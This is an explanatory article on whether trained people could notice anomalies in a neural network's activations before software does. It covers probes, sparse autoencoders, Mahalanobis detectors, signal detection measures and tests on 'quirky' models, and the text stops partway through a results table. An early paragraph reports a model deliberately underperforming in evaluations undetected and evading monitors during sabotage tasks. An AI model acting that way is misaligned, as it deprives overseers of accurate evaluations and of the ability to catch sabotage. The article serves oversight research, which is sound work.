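# Can people detect anomalies in a neural network's internals without being able to explain them?

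## What it means to notice an anomaly without explaining it

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic units. A training process, rather than a programmer, determines its rules by adjusting millions or billions of numbers called weights until the outputs are good enough. No one can tell how the finished network works just by looking at it. Interpretability is the field that studies how these networks work. Researchers usually use other programs to search a network's internal activity for patterns they can name.

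People might also inspect a neural network's internals themselves. Experienced observers in other fields, such as radiologists reading X-rays, sometimes report that something looks wrong before they can point to anything specific. It is an open question whether people could learn to do this with neural networks. They would have to notice something unusual before any software detects it, but they would not need to say what it is.

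The question has become more pressing in 2026 because the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers, may be getting harder to monitor. Developers supervise advanced models partly by reading it, so the less it reveals, the more they need evidence from inside the network. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI saw no evidence of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text. The company still calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. Astra also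 reportedly uses a looped architecture, which runs the same layers repeatedly. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts fear that other companies will adopt and extend this design until models reason in steps that humans can't follow.

### Activations, and how many there are

A language model splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. Each layer revises these lists by mixing information between tokens, keeping their length the same. The numbers that the network's units produce while processing an input are called activations, and they change with every input. One layer's activations for one token form a vector. "Internals" refers to both the activations and the network's weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

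Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized model whose weights anyone can download, gives an idea of the quantities. It has 36 layers, each of which puts out a vector of 4,096 numbers per token, according to *Qwen-Scope* (2026). For a sentence of 20 tokens, that makes:

20 × 36 × 4,096 = 2,949,120 activations

Each layer also contains a wider set of intermediate units, the feed-forward units. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists 12,288 of them per layer, which adds:

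20 × 36 × 12,288 = 8,847,360 activations

The total is about 11.8 million numbers for one ordinary sentence, not counting the intermediate results of the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens.

Showing a person that many numbers is not difficult. *LLM Brainscan*, a 2026 exhibit by the ANU School of Cybernetics, shows all of a small language model's roughly 30 million weights on an 8K screen as the model trains, with one pixel per weight. At one pixel per activation, Qwen3-8B's activations for a 56-token passage would just about fill the same screen. A display is any such picture, or any sound, touch pattern or set of examples that serves the same purpose.

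A viewer may learn little from a picture of a layer's raw activations. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, and human vision relies on this. Neighbouring units in a layer have no such relation. A programmer could reorder the units, and the weights with them, without changing the network's function, yet the picture would look entirely different. *J-Space*, an introductory article on the Hugging Face platform, explains that a concept is typically spread across many activations and behaves approximately like a direction in the space of all of them, while one unit may take part in several unrelated computations. Google's *Activation Atlas* adds that human brains are poor at comparing large numbers of examples without structure. A useful display therefore has to arrange the numbers first, and its designer partly determines what a viewer can notice.

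An anomaly here is a pattern in a network's internals that differs from what the network normally produces on trusted inputs, or from what comparable networks produce. It need not be a fault, since a poem in a language missing from the trusted inputs could also cause an anomaly.

### How software reads activations

The simplest instrument is a probe, a small classifier trained to distinguish activations from cases with a known property from activations from cases without it. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) includes a set of 200 true and 200 false statements, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Berlin". Linear probes separated the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly.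 But a probe is trained to detect only the property in its labels, so somebody must have thought of the problem beforehand.

An unsupervised detector does without labelled anomalies. It takes activations from trusted inputs, summarises them, and scores how far a new case lies from the summary. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new vector, μ is the average of the trusted vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. A deviation counts more in directions where trusted inputs vary little. The detector can miss anomalies that its summary of the trusted inputs doesn't capture. For example, if it scores each layer separately, it will miss a case in which every layer looks ordinary and only the combination is strange.

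A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations instead of scoring them. It is a second network that learns to reproduce a vector from a few active components, called latents, out of a very large set. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to something recognisable. The autoencoders in *Qwen-Scope* turn the 4,096 numbers of a Qwen3-8B layer into about 65,000 latents, with only 50 or 100 active for each token. The 20-token sentence therefore has between 36,000 and 72,000 active latents across all layers, still far more than anyone would read one by one.

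The rewriting also loses whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. If x is the original vector and a the list of latents, then x = decode(a) + e, where e is this remainder. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the remainder ranged from 6% of the variance at the first layer to 53% at a late one, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists released autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B that leave 32% to 42% unexplained. A person who sees only the latents cannot notice an anomaly that sits entirely in the remainder.

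### Detection, localisation and explanation

Suppose a woman has spent several weeks listening to sounds made from the activations of Qwen3-8B, one short clip per sentence, all from trusted inputs. One day a clip sounds wrong to her. A colleague mixes further clips from the same source with normal ones, and she picks them out far more often than she would by chance, which counts as detection. The colleague then asks which word of the sentence, or which layers, the oddity comes from. Her guesses are worthless, so she has failed at localisation. She also can't give an explanation, which would mean saying what the anomaly is and why it arises. In this invented case, the cause is a trojan, a defect that somebody deliberately put into the network so that a particular trigger in the input causes an unexpected output. She can only raise a flag, which is a report that something seems unusual, without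 a stated reason.

A person can notice an anomaly without being able to describe the cue, meaning whatever in the display tipped them off, or without knowing what in the network caused it. UC Santa Barbara's *Peering Inside the Black Box* describes how the scholar Fabian Offert examined images generated from a network that tells explicit pictures from harmless ones. The images that activated it most strongly were plainly unsuitable for the workplace, but it was hard to determine why, so the cue itself was hard to describe. At the other extreme, where Offert had expected noise, most of the images looked like cliffs or dams. That cue was easy to name, but its cause remained conjecture. Another researcher, Goh, suggested that the network's programmers had probably used pictures of cliffs as examples of harmless content.

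Only the first of these reactions resembles tacit detection, in which a person detects something at above-chance rates but cannot state the cue. Studies that ask for explanations are poorly suited to finding it. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants had to name the concept shared by five images that strongly activated a latent of a vision model. They did this for two latents, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water. The researchers then removed responses in which the explanations for both latents were missing or very unspecific. That is sensible in a study of explanation, but it discards people who may have noticed a pattern without being able to describe it.

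### Four claims that can fail separately

The idea that trained people could sense trouble inside a network combines four claims:

1. People detect anomalies in a display of a network's internals more often than chance allows.
2. They cannot state the cue that they use.
3. They do so before automatic methods find the anomaly.
4. The skill extends to kinds of anomaly on which they did not train.

Detection above chance is the easiest to test, but a careless test can produce it for the wrong reason. If the anomalous sentences are longer than the normal ones, their clips may be longer too, and a listener will score well by noticing length.

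In some of the best-known successes of looking inside networks, people could state the cue they had noticed. OpenAI and Google researchers developed activation atlases, which are maps of what the units of an image network jointly represent. In a map of how one network told woks from frying pans, people saw noodles next to the woks. They then added noodles to the corner of a picture and fooled the network 45% of the time. The flaw was unexpected, but they could say at once what it was. A stated cue is more useful for safety because a programmer can turn it into an automatic check. Whether people can identify a cue also depends on how thoroughly the experimenter asks, since someone who cannot readily put it into words may still pick it from a list.

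To show that people notice an anomaly before automatic methods do, researchers have to compare the two, and they often don't. *VISTA* (2024), a method that lays out a latent's examples as a map of pictures, comes close to an example. A latent in Gemma-2-2B had a published label about muscles. People looking at the map saw that the label missed about 40% of the inputs, which had nothing to do with muscles and clustered around words beginning with M, such as "musical" and "mustache". However, the viewers needed a sparse autoencoder to obtain the latent, they could name the pattern, and nobody checked whether a simple program would have found it too. A fair test would give the best available detectors the same activations as the people and hold both to the same rate of false alarms.

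People are likely to lose that comparison in general. As *Cycle-consistent activation oracles* puts it, "humans didn't evolve to read messy activation vectors", whereas machine-learning models are good at such work. Software can also use every number in a vector, while most displays show people only a small fraction of them. People could still have an advantage on anomalies that the software's designers failed to anticipate.

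The most demanding claim is that people can transfer this skill to new kinds of anomaly, and the skill's practical value largely depends on it. A listener who has learned the sound of one type of trojan may have learned nothing about any other. The failure can come from the display as much as from the person. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* points out that an atlas only shows activations that occur in the sampled data. If a new anomaly produces activations outside that sample, the atlas won't show them, and training the viewer won't help.

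### Measuring detection

A person who flags everything catches every anomaly. The number of catches therefore proves nothing without the number of mistakes. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed for this problem, works with two rates. The hit rate H is the share of anomalous displays that a person flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of normal displays that the same person flags. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines them:

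d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is roughly 1. The formula assumes that every display seems strange to the viewer to some degree, that anomalous displays seem stranger on average, and that the viewer flags any display whose strangeness exceeds a personal threshold. The threshold cancels out in the formula, so d′ is just the distance between the average strangeness of anomalous and normal displays, measured in standard deviations.

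The following counts are made up. Each viewer sees 100 anomalous and 100 normal displays.

| Viewer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69 | 31 | 31 | 69 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| B | 84 | 16 | 50 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| C | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.50 |

Viewer B catches more anomalies than viewer A only because B is more willing to report one. Viewer C also catches more than A, but cannot tell anomalies from normal cases at all. Even after 200 trials, the estimate of viewer A's sensitivity is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 1.4.

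AUROC, the measure in the last column, is common in machine learning. It is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. If impressions of strangeness follow normal distributions with equal variance, it follows directly from d′. Let normal cases have mean 0 and anomalies mean d′, both with variance 1. The difference between a random anomaly and a random normal case then has mean d′ and variance 2, and the probability that this difference is positive is:

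AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A d′ of 1 gives 0.76, and a d′ of 2 gives 0.92. The formula puts people and software on one scale. The true-or-false probes mentioned above reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on their easiest data, which would correspond to a d′ of about 4.

Some experiments report only the percentage of correct answers. When a person must pick the anomalous one of two displays, that percentage estimates the AUROC directly. With three or five displays it does not, because guessing is then right 33% or 20% of the time instead of 50%. Neither the percentage nor the AUROC is enough to calculate what share of flags would be correct in daily use, because that also depends on how rare anomalies are.

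### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained people on displays of a network's raw activations and then tested whether they could flag anomalies, so none of the four claims has been directly supported or refuted.

The closest thing to a test comes from research on aids for blind people. In *Deep Sensory Substitution*, Port, Kim and Patel (2020) started with a network that turns a photograph of a face into a vector of 128 numbers, so that pictures of the same person end up close together. They trained a second network to turn these vectors into one-second, speech-like sounds that differed more the further apart the vectors were. Participants heard three reference clips, each from a different person's face, and sorted eight more clips by their similarity to these. The 15 people who heard the distance-preserving sounds got 67% right, compared with the 33% expected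 from guessing.

This shows that people can use some information from inside a network when they hear it as sound, even with hardly any instruction. The result is weaker than it looks, though. Six other people heard sounds from a version without the distance rule and still got 57% right. With 120 judgements in one group and 48 in the other, the gap is only about 1.2 standard errors, so the rule may have contributed little. Port and colleagues also discarded about 68% of the tests they generated because the three people's vectors did not separate cleanly. This was reasonable because they wanted to test the sounds and not the face network, but it left only the easy tests. Most importantly, participants judged how similar the sounds were, and nobody asked them whether a sound was abnormal.

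Researchers have studied longer practice even less. Port and colleagues mention a 2019 prototype by Viktor Tóth and Lauri Parkkonen that turned a network's codes for hand postures into sound. One author trained himself on it and learned to recognise 15 postures with better than chance accuracy. This result comes from one person, who already knew how the system worked and was learning known categories.

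Artists and students have built displays that could be used for a proper test. Yu (2026), in *Listening to Black Boxes*, maps the internal values of neural networks to pitch, loudness and timbre. Füllemann (2025), in *Dialog*, turned the layer outputs of a language model into bells and chords in virtual reality and noticed that a repeated phrase brought back the same harmonic movement. But he wrote that an earlier version, in which users could replay the same sentence under the same conditions, would most likely yield no valuable new insight into the model, partly because listeners can remember only so many chords and timbres. His user test evaluated the experience and did not measure detection.

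The remaining evidence is indirect, and each kind bears on a different part of the question. In some experiments, people pick the odd one out among examples that activate a latent. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this without stating reasons and were right 65% of the time, against 20% by chance. However, they were their own test subjects, and they read texts, not activations. In other experiments, people look for faults that researchers planted in a network so that they would know the right answer. Some researchers have also described noticing something odd in a network and understanding it later. Psychology and medicine offer much better measurements of people who detect what they cannot describe, and of how far trained perception carries over to unfamiliar material, but the signals in those studies don't come from neural networks.

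## Theory: when a person could notice what an algorithm misses

One simple objection is that detecting anomalies doesn't require a person. A computer makes the display from the network's activations, so the display can't contain any information that the activations lack. If a person can tell from the display that something is unusual, some program could tell as well.

### The computability argument

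Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. The display is a function of the activations. If x stands for the activations, the viewer sees g(x).
2. The viewer's verdict depends only on the display, so it is a function h of g(x).
3. The combination h(g(x)) is also a function of the activations, so some program could compute it.
4. People therefore add nothing to what software can detect.

Step 1 is true by construction. It also means that the best possible detector with access to the activations is at least as good as the best one with access only to the display, because a program with the activations can always compute the display from them.

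Step 2 is often false. A viewer may know that an input came from a suspicious account, or may remember a similar picture from last month. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a statistical test for this kind of extra information. Let X be the inputs available to an algorithm, Y the truth and Ŷ the expert's verdict. If the expert uses nothing beyond X, the verdict carries no further information about the truth once X is fixed:

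Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

The test looks for pairs of cases with nearly identical X, swaps the expert's two verdicts in a random selection of pairs, and checks whether the verdicts become less accurate. If they do, the expert could tell apart cases that look alike in the recorded data. The researchers applied the test to emergency doctors who decided whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The doctors used valuable information that a standard risk score lacked, although the score was arguably more accurate overall. So a person who is less accurate than an algorithm can still have information that would improve its predictions.

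These doctors had extra information because they met the patients. Someone looking at a display of activations could get extra information only from what they know about the input, the network or earlier displays, and a program could use most of that too if somebody wrote it down.

Step 3 would fail only if human perception did something that no computer could imitate, and nothing in this subject requires that assumption. But the step proves only that a suitable program exists mathematically. Nobody can write it yet, because the viewer can't say what h is. One way to obtain it is to train a program on the viewer's verdicts, and an old experiment suggests that this would work well. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) describes how the psychologist Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from the 11 scales of a personality test, then fitted a simple statistical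 model to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they lacked the clinicians' inconsistency. A viewer can probably be replaced in the same way, but only after flagging enough displays for a program to learn from.

Step 4 therefore doesn't follow. The argument rules out a permanent human advantage that comes from the display alone, but it doesn't settle who notices a particular anomaly first. A detector can't work until somebody has chosen which layers it reads, what it computes and which inputs count as trusted. Kahneman and Klein list conditions for building a good algorithm, including a reliable, measurable criterion and a body of similar cases, and neither of these is available for an anomaly that nobody has thought of. This difficulty is familiar in mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to flag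 outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons. Erik writes in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that the field has no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism and relies on intuitive judgements about what should count.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, put this reply into mathematical form. They replace "any algorithm" with a class F of algorithms that are feasible in practice. A set of cases S is indistinguishable to this class if every algorithm f in F is nearly useless within it:

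|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

Here α is a small tolerance. A person's verdicts may still be related to the truth within S, either because the person has extra information or applies a rule that isn't in F. The paper proves that a simple regression on those verdicts then has a smaller squared error than any algorithm in F, by at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α.

Suppose that half the displays in such a set are anomalous and that a viewer judges 70% of each kind correctly. The viewer then flags half of all displays, and 35% of all displays are both anomalous and flagged. The covariance is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the guaranteed improvement is 4 × 0.10² = 0.04. An algorithm that can only guess has a squared error of 0.25. The viewer's help reduces this error to 0.21, a modest gain that no algorithm in the class could achieve alone.

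In their study of chest X-rays, the researchers could identify in advance a group of nearly 30% of patients for whom human judgement improved on the algorithms' predictions of a collapsed lung. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a group exists for activations. Finding one also requires known outcomes, which for neural networks would usually mean faults that researchers planted themselves.

### What a viewer can see in 4,096 dimensions

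A person's chance of being the first to notice something depends heavily on the display. One layer of Qwen3-8B has 4,096 activations. In a simplified version of that layer, each activation varies independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 on normal inputs, and an anomaly adds a fixed vector of length 10 in an unknown direction. Many real activations vary together, but the simplified case can be calculated exactly.

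The best instrument is a probe trained on the right direction, which measures how far each case lies along it. Normal cases average 0 and anomalous ones average 10, both with a standard deviation of 1, so d′ = 10 and mistakes would practically never happen.

Without the direction, a detector can use the length of the whole vector, since adding something to the activations tends to make the vector longer. The square of a standard normal number has mean 1 and variance 2. For normal cases, the sum of 4,096 such squares therefore has mean 4,096 and variance 8,192, which is a standard deviation of 90.5. If the anomaly adds δ to one activation, the mean of its square rises by δ² and the variance by 4δ². Over all activations the δ² add up to 10² = 100. The squared length of anomalous cases thus has mean 4,196 and variance 8,592, or a standard deviation of 92.7. This gives:

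d′ ≈ 100 / 91.6 ≈ 1.1

AUROC ≈ Φ(100 / √(8,192 + 8,592)) = Φ(0.77) ≈ 0.78

The value 91.6 is the root-mean-square of the two standard deviations. A more sophisticated program could not do much better if the anomaly spreads over many activations. *Adaptive estimation of the sparsity in the Gaussian vector model* (Carpentier and Verzelen, 2017) reports that a test of squared length is close to optimal when the shift affects more than about √n of the n activations, where √n is 64 in this case.

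Now suppose a person sees each case as a dot on a flat picture. The computer makes the picture by choosing two perpendicular directions at random and plotting the position of the case along each of them. The noise still has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, but most of the anomaly is gone. Its squared length of 100 is shared among 4,096 directions, and the picture shows two of them. On average, the squared shift in the picture is:

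100 × 2 / 4,096 = 0.049

The square root of this is 0.22, which is the d′ of an ideal viewer and gives an AUROC of Φ(0.22/√2) ≈ 0.56. An experimenter would need about 1,000 displays, half of them anomalous, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this viewer from someone who guesses. Choosing the plane at random is unlikely to help much, because only about one random plane in a billion would show a shift of 1 or more.

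Even 0.22 is optimistic, because it assumes the viewer has already learned which way anomalous dots tend to move. A newcomer can only judge how far a dot is from the centre, which gives an AUROC of about 0.51.

The viewer does much better with many cases at once. If 100 anomalous cases share the same shift, their dots form a cloud whose centre lies 0.22 away from the normal centre. The average of 100 dots varies much less than a single dot, with a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1. The sensitivity rises tenfold:

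d′ = 0.22 / 0.1 = 2.2

| Basis of the judgement | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Position along the anomaly's own direction | 10 | above 0.999 |
| Length of the whole vector | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| Random plane, one case | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Random plane, 100 anomalous cases together | 2.2 | 0.94 |

Someone who doesn't know the direction of the shift would still reach an AUROC of about 0.85 with the group. But somebody has to group the 100 anomalous cases before anyone knows they are anomalous. This might happen by accident, for example if they all come from the same user. If only 10 of the 100 are anomalous, the centre moves a tenth as far and d′ falls back to 0.22. Software also gains from groups. An algorithm that measured the length of the average vector would separate these two groups almost perfectly.

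If the anomaly is in a single activation, the best picture is instead a plain grid with one pixel per activation. The anomalous pixel would have a value of about 10, while the largest of 4,096 noise values exceeds 5 in only about one case in 400. Anyone would notice that pixel, but a program that looks for the largest value would also find it. If the same anomaly is spread evenly over all the activations, each pixel changes by only 10/64, or about 0.16, and the grid looks normal.

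### Choosing a better view

A designer can do better than choosing a random plane. If the plane captures a share s of the anomaly's squared length, the sensitivity is d′ = 10√s. A random plane captures 0.05% on average. Capturing 1% would raise d′ to 1, and capturing 25% would raise it to 5. A designer could therefore make a useful display with only a rough idea of the anomaly's direction.

Statisticians have long studied projection pursuit, in which a program searches for such views automatically. It looks for directions in which the data look interesting, which usually means that they don't follow a bell curve. The search is necessary because interesting views are rare. Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* that, under suitable conditions, most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look approximately like a bell curve. Even data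 with clear groupings can therefore look featureless from most angles.

But a search over thousands of directions will also find patterns in noise. *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) cites a result by Pires and Branco that if the number of dimensions is at least one less than the number of data points, some projection will show the points in any chosen two-dimensional arrangement. With 4,096 dimensions, each axis of the picture has 4,096 adjustable weights and one adjustable offset, so it can put up to 4,097 points at any positions along it. Someone could therefore choose a projection in which 4,000 normal cases spell out a word.

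The same thing happens with no intention to deceive. Suppose the designer suspects a group of 100 cases and picks the direction that runs from the normal centre to the group's average. If the group is in fact normal, its average still lies some distance from the centre by chance, typically:

√(4,096 / 100) = 6.4

Along the chosen direction, the 100 dots would sit 6.4 standard deviations from the rest even if the group were normal, and any viewer would flag them. If the group contains the anomaly, the separation is about 11.9. The designer can tell the two apart by plotting new cases along the same direction, because the separation then drops to 0 for the normal group and stays at about 8.4 for the anomalous one.

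*Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) identifies exactly which one-dimensional patterns a broad class of search algorithms can produce from pure Gaussian noise, when the numbers of points and dimensions are comparable. A pattern outside this set suggests that the data have real structure. Since real activations aren't Gaussian, an experimenter would do better to measure directly what the search produces when there is no anomaly, using null displays made from data known to contain none. The computer has to run the same search for each null display as for the real one, or the real display will have an unfair advantage.

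Another remedy is to search fewer directions. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) studies the case where some directions are known to contain only noise, so the search can leave them out. More data also helps. With 409,600 cases, the chance separation in the example would shrink from 6.4 to 0.1.

Using a program to search for the display also weakens the claim that people notice anomalies before automatic methods do. If the program had to find the direction along which the anomaly stands out, it did most of the detection, and the viewer only decides whether the pattern matters. That judgment may still be valuable, but it is a smaller contribution than noticing the anomaly first.

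### When to trust an intuition

Even with a good display, people need training to recognise what is normal. Kahneman had mostly studied errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and others who make good decisions quickly, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting the intuitions of experienced professionals. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable relation to what the person is trying to judge. The person also needs enough opportunity to learn these cues, through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

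The cues have to be specifiable in principle, but the person doesn't need to know what they are. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could detect dangerous infections in newborn babies before blood tests came back positive. The nurses initially couldn't say how, but researchers interviewed them about specific cases and identified a range of cues, some not yet in the medical literature.

Work with activations partly meets the requirement of regularity. A network with fixed weights is more consistent than a patient, since it produces practically the same activations whenever it receives the same input. But the strength of the relation between the visible cue and the anomaly also matters. In a random plane with a d′ of 0.22, the cue is real but very weak, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that algorithms outperform people in such conditions. Statistical methods are better at finding weak cues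 and apply them consistently. A well-chosen display could offer a strong cue, at least for one network. A new version of the model may have differently arranged activations, so the viewer might have to learn the cues from scratch.

Feedback is easy to provide in training if researchers plant the faults, because they can tell the viewer the right answer after every display. At ten seconds per display, a viewer would see 3,600 in ten hours. That may be enough for some cues. Kahneman and Klein point out that a child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples. Chess masters, however, need an estimated 10,000 hours of practice. A more serious concern is that the planted faults may not resemble real ones. Erik warns that tests with known answers might all be poor substitutes for realistic cases, and that it might be hard to find out whether they are.

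In actual use, the viewer would get very little feedback, and some of it could be misleading. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for situations that teach people the wrong lesson. Their example is an early 20th-century physician who had frequent intuitions about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected them and his predictions came true. A milder version of this problem could arise if investigators examine only the cases the viewer flags. They would not learn about the anomalies the viewer missed, and if they looked hard enough to find something odd in nearly every flagged case, the viewer would conclude that nearly every flag was correct.

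This creates a problem for the reply to the computability argument. The reply was that people have an advantage where nobody can build a detector because there is no clear criterion and no collection of similar cases. But without a criterion or similar cases, people also get no useful feedback to learn from.

A person and an algorithm can both still learn from normal data, which is available in almost unlimited quantities. A viewer could study trusted displays until they become familiar and then report anything that doesn't fit. This seems the most plausible form of the skill. Kahneman and Klein regard recognising that a situation is anomalous as one sign of genuine expertise, and mention physicians who realise that a case fits no familiar category. However, Kahneman and Klein also found that people can't reliably distinguish their good intuitions from their bad ones, so the viewer's confidence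 would be a poor guide to whether a flag is correct.

The general record of human judgement against algorithms is also discouraging. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, in which algorithms did better in 63, the two did about equally well in 65, and people did better in only 8. But in all of these studies, somebody had already decided what the algorithm should predict and from which information, so the results provide little evidence about who would notice an unforeseen problem first.

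The philosopher Michael Polanyi offered an explanation of why people can't always name the cue they use. His best-known statement of it, quoted in *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, is that "we can know more than we can tell". He distinguished between focal awareness of what a person attends to and subsidiary awareness of the details they rely on to do so. Someone who listens to a clip made from activations attends to whether it sounds right, and relies on pitch and rhythm without attending to them. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* describes this relation as attending *from* the details *to* the whole. People can describe what they attend to, but are unsure or entirely ignorant of what they only rely on. Polanyi also held that focusing entirely on a detail destroys its meaning, so asking viewers to name the cue after every display might make them worse at detecting it. His account is compatible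 with the computability argument, because a cue that the viewer can't state may still be a simple function of the activations. But it gives no reason to think that an unexplained feeling is correct.

### What a person could add

A person has expectations about structure that nobody has written into the software. Suppose two sentences differ only in a first name, but their displays look completely different. Each display may be ordinary on its own, so a detector that scores one sentence at a time will find nothing. A viewer who understands the sentences may still be surprised that the displays differ so much. In the terms of *Auditing for Human Expertise*, the viewer's expectation is information beyond X. A programmer could easily automate this comparison, but only after someone had noticed the difference.

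People can also make comparisons that nobody planned, such as between a picture from today's model and one they remember from an earlier version. People are poor at comparing large collections, so this is most likely to help when there are only a few displays and each position means the same thing in all of them.

A person's most important potential advantage is not having to decide beforehand what kind of anomaly to look for. They can notice an unexpected gap, a cluster or a repeated shape in the same picture. A detector that uses only the length of the vector will miss any anomaly that rotates the vector without changing its length.

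This freedom raises the risk of false alarms, because people readily see patterns that mean nothing. *Pattern machines that we don't understand* gives the example of pareidolia, seeing faces in objects that have none. Suppose a viewer watches 20 independent features of a display and flags it if any of them looks more extreme than in 95% of normal displays. The viewer will then flag 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of normal displays. To lower that rate to 5%, the viewer has to raise the threshold for each feature from 1.64 to 2.80 standard deviations. If an anomaly changes just one feature, with a d′ of 2, a viewer who watches only that feature at the same 5% false-alarm rate will catch it 64% of the time, while one who watches all 20 will catch it about 25% of the time. Software that scans 20 features has the same problem, but its programmer can count the features and set the threshold accordingly, whereas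 a person may not know how many features they respond to.

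## What automatic detectors already find in activations

Several kinds of program now search a network's internals for anomalies, and some are almost perfect on the tasks that suit them. People can be the first to notice only the anomalies these programs haven't already found. Most of the programs can't explain what they flag either. They output a score, and someone still has to work out what caused it.

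### Measuring the distance from normal

The Mahalanobis distance is the standard example of an unsupervised detector. It is easiest to follow with only two activations:

1. The researcher runs trusted inputs through the network and records both activations. Suppose they average 10 and 20, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation ρ is 0.9, so when one is high, the other usually is too.
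2. For a new input, the program expresses each activation as a number of standard deviations from its average. These two numbers are z₁ and z₂.
3. It combines them into a squared distance, using the two-activation version of the general formula:

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

4. It flags the input if D² exceeds a threshold that few trusted inputs exceed.

Take one input with activations of 12 and 22, and another with 11 and 19. The first is two standard deviations above average on both counts:

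D² = (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 4.2

The second is only one standard deviation from each average, but in opposite directions:

D² = (1 + 1.8 + 1) / 0.19 = 20

If the trusted inputs follow a bell curve, about 12% of them lie further out than the first input, but only about one in 22,000 lies further out than the second. A threshold of 9.2, which would flag 1% of trusted inputs, would flag the second input but not the first.

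A person looking at a scatter plot of these two activations would also see that the second input doesn't fit the pattern. But the program can do the same calculation with thousands of activations, which are too many to show in a scatter plot. The calculation needs a lot of trusted data. For a layer with 4,096 activations, the covariance matrix contains about 8.4 million different numbers, and the matrix can't be inverted if there are fewer trusted inputs than activations.

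### Quirky models

The best-documented tests of such detectors come from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. They concern mechanistic anomaly detection, a problem Paul Christiano introduced in 2022. The group trained "quirky" language models that answer as accurately as they can when a prompt mentions Alice, but follow a fallible rule when it mentions Bob. In addition problems, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so that 12 + 14 = 36. On some other datasets, his rule often gives the right answer. The detector learns only from easy Alice prompts and must then tell hard Bob prompts from hard Alice prompts.

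In early tests, the average AUROC across all datasets was 0.95, and it was close to 0.99 where the models had become strongly quirky. However, a detector could have succeeded just by detecting which name was in the prompt. The group therefore replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names and tested the detectors on names that did not appear in the trusted data.

This made the task harder on several datasets. With Mistral 7B, the Mahalanobis distance detector had an average AUROC of 0.87 in EleutherAI's first report. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) gives a lower average of 0.82. The detector was almost perfect on most datasets and unreliable on a few, so the average of 0.87 doesn't correspond to a single d′. If all datasets were alike, d′ would be about 1.6.

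Scoring a whole batch of inputs together raised the average to 0.94. The program first rescales the activations so that trusted inputs vary equally in every direction. It then looks for a direction in which the new batch varies more than the trusted inputs do, and scores each input partly by its position along that direction. The anomalies all shift the activations in a similar way, so they are easier to detect together, just as 100 anomalous dots are easier to recognise than one. Bob has only one rule, but EleutherAI points out that the advantage might disappear if there were more kinds of anomaly than anomalous examples, because each example could then be of a new kind.

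The results were much worse on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model that the group had held out as a check. The table shows the average AUROC over all detectors and the AUROC of the best one for three of the datasets from Johnston and colleagues. Both models had learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on all three.

| Questions about | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
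|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
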